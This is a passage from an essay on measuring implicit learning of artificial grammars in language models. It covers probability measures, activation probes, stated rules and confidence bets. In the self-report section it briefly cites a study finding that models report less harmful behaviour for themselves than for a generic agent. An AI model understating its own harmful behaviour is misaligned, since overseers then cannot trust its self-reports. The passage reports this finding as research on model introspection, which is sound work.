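Dividing the logarithm by the number of letters removes most of the effect of length. In the example, TXM then scores −2.0 and the long grammatical string −0.6. But a single wrong letter matters less in a long string. TPPPPPPPXM scores −1.1, much better than TXM, though both contain the same error.

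Letter frequency distorts the comparison as well. Q and Z are rare in English, so a model may give a low probability to a grammatical string such as DZZGR for reasons unrelated to the study strings. A measure called SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio) corrects for both length and frequency:

SLOR = (1/N) Σₙ [log p(wₙ | E, w₁ … wₙ₋₁) − log p(wₙ)]

N is the number of letters, and p(wₙ) is the overall frequency of the nth letter. Hu and colleagues estimated these frequencies from a large sample of web text. For artificial grammars, it isn't obvious whether the frequencies should come from ordinary text or from the study strings. If they came from the six study strings, they would not affect the comparison between TPPXS and TPPXM, because S and M each occur three times in those strings.

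### What probability can reveal about grammaticality

Hu and colleagues' analysis explains why probability works for some comparisons and fails for others. They treat each sentence as an attempt to express a message m, which occasionally goes wrong. Under their assumptions, a grammatical sentence s and an ungrammatical sentence s′ that attempts the same message have roughly these probabilities:

- P(s) ≈ P(m)
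- P(s′) ≈ ε × A × P(m)

ε is the small probability of an error, and A is roughly constant. The probability of the message cancels when one compares the two sentences, so what remains reflects grammaticality. If the messages differ, the more common message can win. For example, GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

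Hu and colleagues tested this on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the two sentences in a pair tended to be probable or improbable together. Larger differences in probability also went with larger differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. The models ranked about 80 per cent of pairs correctly. Hu and colleagues then pooled the English sentences and compared all the grammatical ones with all the ungrammatical ones. The AUC, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency.

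The study suggests that experimenters should compare matched strings rather than look for a cut-off that separates all grammatical strings from all ungrammatical ones. But it concerns natural language, and letter strings, unlike sentences, have no message. TPPXM is also one letter away from two grammatical strings, TPPXS and VPPXM, so it could be a failed attempt at either. This alone should not invalidate the comparison, since an error that can arise in two ways is still improbable if errors are rare.

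A more serious difference is that the analysis assumes the model has learned a fairly accurate distribution from a large body of text, which nobody can assume after six or fifteen study strings. The experimenter would have to check that it is the study strings that shift the probabilities. A crossover design could test this, since exchanging the endings of the study strings should reverse the preference for TPPXS over TPPXM.

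### A classifier trained on activations

A model's activations may contain information about grammaticality that its probabilities mix with other things. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

p(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations in one layer at the end of the sentence, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged copies by inserting or deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They trained the probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on established collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where the mistakes are much subtler, such as "The cats licked itself".

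The probe beat length-corrected probability for all six models when the researchers ignored how the sentences were paired. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC rose from about 0.60 to 0.76 on one large English collection and from about 0.69 to 0.81 on another. On matched pairs its advantage was smaller, with about 84 per cent correct against 78 for probability, and for one model it nearly vanished. The English probe also worked to some extent in six other languages, although probability was better on matched pairs in Dutch.

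Wang and colleagues also tested pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible, such as "The actor won the battle" and "The actor won the award". On these pairs, the probe did worse than probability. This is good evidence that the probe measures something closer to grammaticality than to likelihood, since a probe that measured only likelihood should have done about equally well on both tests.

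These results also concern only natural language. Wang and colleagues think models probably represent grammaticality in formal languages too, but they did not test this. The probe's advantage may well be smaller on letter strings, because much of it seems to come from ignoring plausibility, which letter strings don't have. The models had also learned English from trillions of tokens, but would have to learn an artificial grammar from a few lines in the prompt.

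A probe for letter strings would also need carefully chosen training examples. If all its ungrammatical examples were random one-letter changes like TPMXS, it might learn only to detect unfamiliar letter pairs. The experimenter should therefore include ungrammatical strings like TPPXM, whose letter pairs are all familiar, and train the probe on some grammars and test it on others. Running the same probe on the test strings without any study strings in the prompt would also help. If it still did better than chance, the grammatical and ungrammatical test strings would differ in some way that the probe could detect without the model having learned the grammar. Even if the probe passed these checks, the model might not use the information when it answers, as Dai and colleagues found with other sequences.

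### Comparing a stated rule with the model's answers

The remaining method is to ask the model for its rule. Grading the rule against the true grammar doesn't show whether it describes how the model classifies. To find out, the experimenter has to apply the rule mechanically to every test item, ideally with a short program, and count how often the result matches the model's answer.

Suppose a model judges six items as follows and then states one of two rules. Rule A is "T or V, then any number of Ps, then X, then S or M". Rule B is the correct rule of the example grammar.

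| Test item | Model's answer | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPPXS | yes | yes | yes |
| VPPXM | yes | yes | yes |
| TPPXM | yes | yes | no |
| VPPXS | yes | yes | no |
| TPMXS | no | no | no |
| PPXS | no | no | no |
| Matches the model's answers | – | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Matches the true grammar | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

If the model states rule A, it describes its own answers perfectly but gets the grammar wrong, whereas rule B describes the grammar perfectly but not the model's answers. The items the model got wrong are the most informative, because a correct rule can't reproduce its mistakes.

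A model's stated rule can also agree with many of its judgements by chance. If a model accepts 80 per cent of items and an unrelated rule also accepts 80 per cent, they will agree on 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A stricter baseline is the rule that a different model states after seeing the same study strings. If that rule predicts the first model's answers as well as the first model's own rule does, the agreement doesn't suggest that the first model had any special knowledge of how it classified.

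A model asked to state a rule usually still has the study strings in its prompt, so it can work out a rule for the first time at that point. The stated rule may therefore be correct but have had no influence on the model's earlier answers.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

The main early study is *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024), most of which dates from the first half of 2023. The researchers gave models labelled strings of five words or digits, from which the models had to work out simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They also tested the models on altered strings, for example with a key word misspelled or replaced by a synonym, to check that the models classified by something close to the intended rule. Each model then had to state the rules for the three rule types it classified best.

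GPT-3 stated an acceptable rule 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4 72 per cent. The researchers also trained GPT-3 to classify by ten types of rule until it was more than 90 per cent accurate on both ordinary and altered strings. It then stated none of 200 rules correctly, even with labelled examples in the prompt. After further training on correct explanations, it still stated no rules correctly for seven of the ten types.

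The trained GPT-3 seems able to use a rule it cannot state, though training a model to reply only "True" or "False" may also make it worse at describing anything. When it only had to choose between two descriptions, it did better than chance on five of the ten types, so some of the failure probably lay in producing the description. Sherburn and colleagues accepted a rule if it fitted the model's behaviour on a wide range of strings, even if it was not the intended one, a criterion close to the mechanical test.

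In one experiment, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used that test on GPT-4, checking whether the rules it states reproduce its own classifications. Their task descends from Bruner's experiments. The model sees sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, learns from feedback which ones are "wudsy", and has to find the rule, such as "blue or small, but not both". Across the study, language models fitted people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier models of this task, which build rules from logical operators.

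More recent work suggests that models still state patterns less reliably than they use them. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model saw a few points from an unknown function and predicted others. Sometimes its predictions rose in a roughly straight line, but when asked to describe the pattern, it called the trend unclear and reported low confidence. A model can extend a line from neighbouring points without identifying the line as a whole. Similarly, it could continue TPPX correctly by matching it to similar stretches in the study strings, and then have no rule to report.

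*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) used a text game to score separately how well people and models act on rules and how well they state them. In one version, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role determines the weapon's colour. People did 13 per cent better than the strongest model at acting on such rules, but 30 per cent better at stating them. The correlation between acting and stating was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people. The models therefore seem particularly weak at stating rules. But only seven people took part, and two of them were linguists, who may be unusually good at stating rules. The models were also small or medium-sized, such as GPT-5.4-mini, and larger ones may do better.

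Other researchers ask whether models can describe how training has changed them. This is closer to Reber's procedure because the models can no longer see the examples. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can describe behaviours they acquired in training without being trained to do so. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to a model's weights was enough to produce this ability.

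*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more sceptical. It compares models' predictions about their own behaviour with predictions made without consulting the model, a baseline that earlier work lacked. Models' descriptions of themselves were mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general. When a behaviour was harmful, models reported less of it for themselves than for a generic agent. Training improved the reports, but they partly described the model as it was before training. A model trained on one grammar and then on another might likewise state the old rule, so experimenters should check the stated rule against the model's current answers.

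### Confidence and bets

Most measures of awareness in people have an obvious counterpart for models, but none carries over completely.

| Measure for people | Counterpart for a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the rules | Stating a rule after the test | The model can work out a new rule from the prompt |
| Letter-by-letter test | Probabilities of the next letter | String probability consists of these same numbers, so they are no separate check |
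| Guessing criterion | Accuracy of answers that the model calls guesses | The word "guess" may be a habit of phrasing |
| Zero-correlation criterion | Confidence in right and wrong answers | Stated and computed confidence can disagree |
| Wagering | High or low bets on each answer | The model has nothing to lose |
| Choosing "rules", "memory" or "intuition" | The same question | The model may repeat how people usually explain such answers |

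Confidence is the most promising of these because a researcher can measure it in two ways, by asking the model for a percentage or by reading off the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". Sherburn and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which language models were well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the answers they gave with 70 per cent confidence were right. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with artificial grammar strings.

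A model's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its chosen answer can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model gets 66 of 100 strings right and states 90 per cent confidence every time. Its knowledge would count as unconscious by the zero-correlation criterion, because its stated confidence doesn't vary with its accuracy, though this may reflect only a habit of writing "90 per cent". But the probability of its chosen answer might average 0.8 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, which would show that the model is less certain, on average, when it makes mistakes. This probability is part of how the model arrives at its answer, however, and not a separate judgement of that answer.

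*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) simulated bets with much smaller networks. One network learned to reproduce letter strings from an artificial grammar. A second received the difference between the first network's input and output, and placed a high or low bet on whether the first had classified the string correctly. The second network had already learned to bet using random patterns, so it could not simply learn which strings deserve a high bet. The paper compared the networks with the participants in Persaud and colleagues' experiment, and counted a bet as good if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. The last two columns below follow from the paper's figures.

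| | Answers right (%) | Good bets (%) | High bets when right (%) | High bets when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People not told the rules | 80.5 | 49 | 45 | 33 |
| People told the rules | 73 | 73 | 73 | 27 |
| Networks, short training | 72 | 56 | 51 | 30 |
| Networks, long training | 98 | 65 | 65 | 25 |

Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the networks with short training classified well but bet poorly, like people who had not been told the rules. But these networks bet high on 51 per cent of their right answers and only 30 per cent of their wrong ones, so their bets did contain information about accuracy. The share of good bets (high when right, low when wrong) obscures this because it also depends on how often the network bets high. After long training, always betting high would have made 98 per cent of the networks' bets good, but only 65 per cent were. Longer training is also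 a poor substitute for telling someone the rules, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

A newer version appears in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Vargas, Kastel and colleagues gave the networks three passes through the strings in the "implicit" condition and twelve in the "explicit" one. They report the following accuracies for short training, where chance is 15 per cent:

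| | Without the betting network | With the betting network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation | 54 | 57 |
| Activation that builds up gradually in the first network | 61 | 62 |

The betting network therefore helped a little, and gradual activation accounted for most of the gain. These figures measure performance on the grammar task. They are evidence about whether monitoring helps a network learn, but they don't show how well the bets tracked right and wrong answers.

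For a language model, the closest equivalent to the second network would be a probe trained to predict whether the model's answer is right. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the model's activations contain this information, but the model might still be unable to use it, for example when asked to place a bet.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

Reber called knowledge implicit when people had it without being aware of what they knew. Work on language models often uses the word for anything a model does not write out. Wang and colleagues call grammaticality implicit because it is represented in hidden layers, and other researchers call an answer implicit because no reasoning text comes before it. *Implicit In-Context Learning* even uses the term for answers to direct questions about the grammar.

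Direct answering is implicit only in this second sense. A person who silently applies the rule "T goes with S" also writes nothing down, but her knowledge is fully conscious. When a model does write out a rule, this does not show that it is aware of anything, or even that it followed the rule.

Pasquali and colleagues distinguish knowledge *in* a system from knowledge *for* the system, which is easier to test in a model. A simple recurrent network trained to predict letters has knowledge of the grammar in it, since its activations reflect the grammar's states, but it can use this knowledge only for prediction. Knowledge is available for the system if the system can also use it for other purposes, such as betting on an answer. Pasquali and colleagues don't claim that any of their networks is conscious.

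By that standard, a language model that prefers TPPXS to TPPXM has knowledge of the endings in the system. If it can also correct TPPXM when asked, bet sensibly on its answers and state a rule that reproduces them, including the mistakes, then the knowledge is available for other uses and the model just hadn't stated it. If the preference appears only in the probabilities, the model resembles Reber's participants in that it can't report what it has learned. None of these tests can show whether it is unaware of that knowledge in the sense that a person can be.
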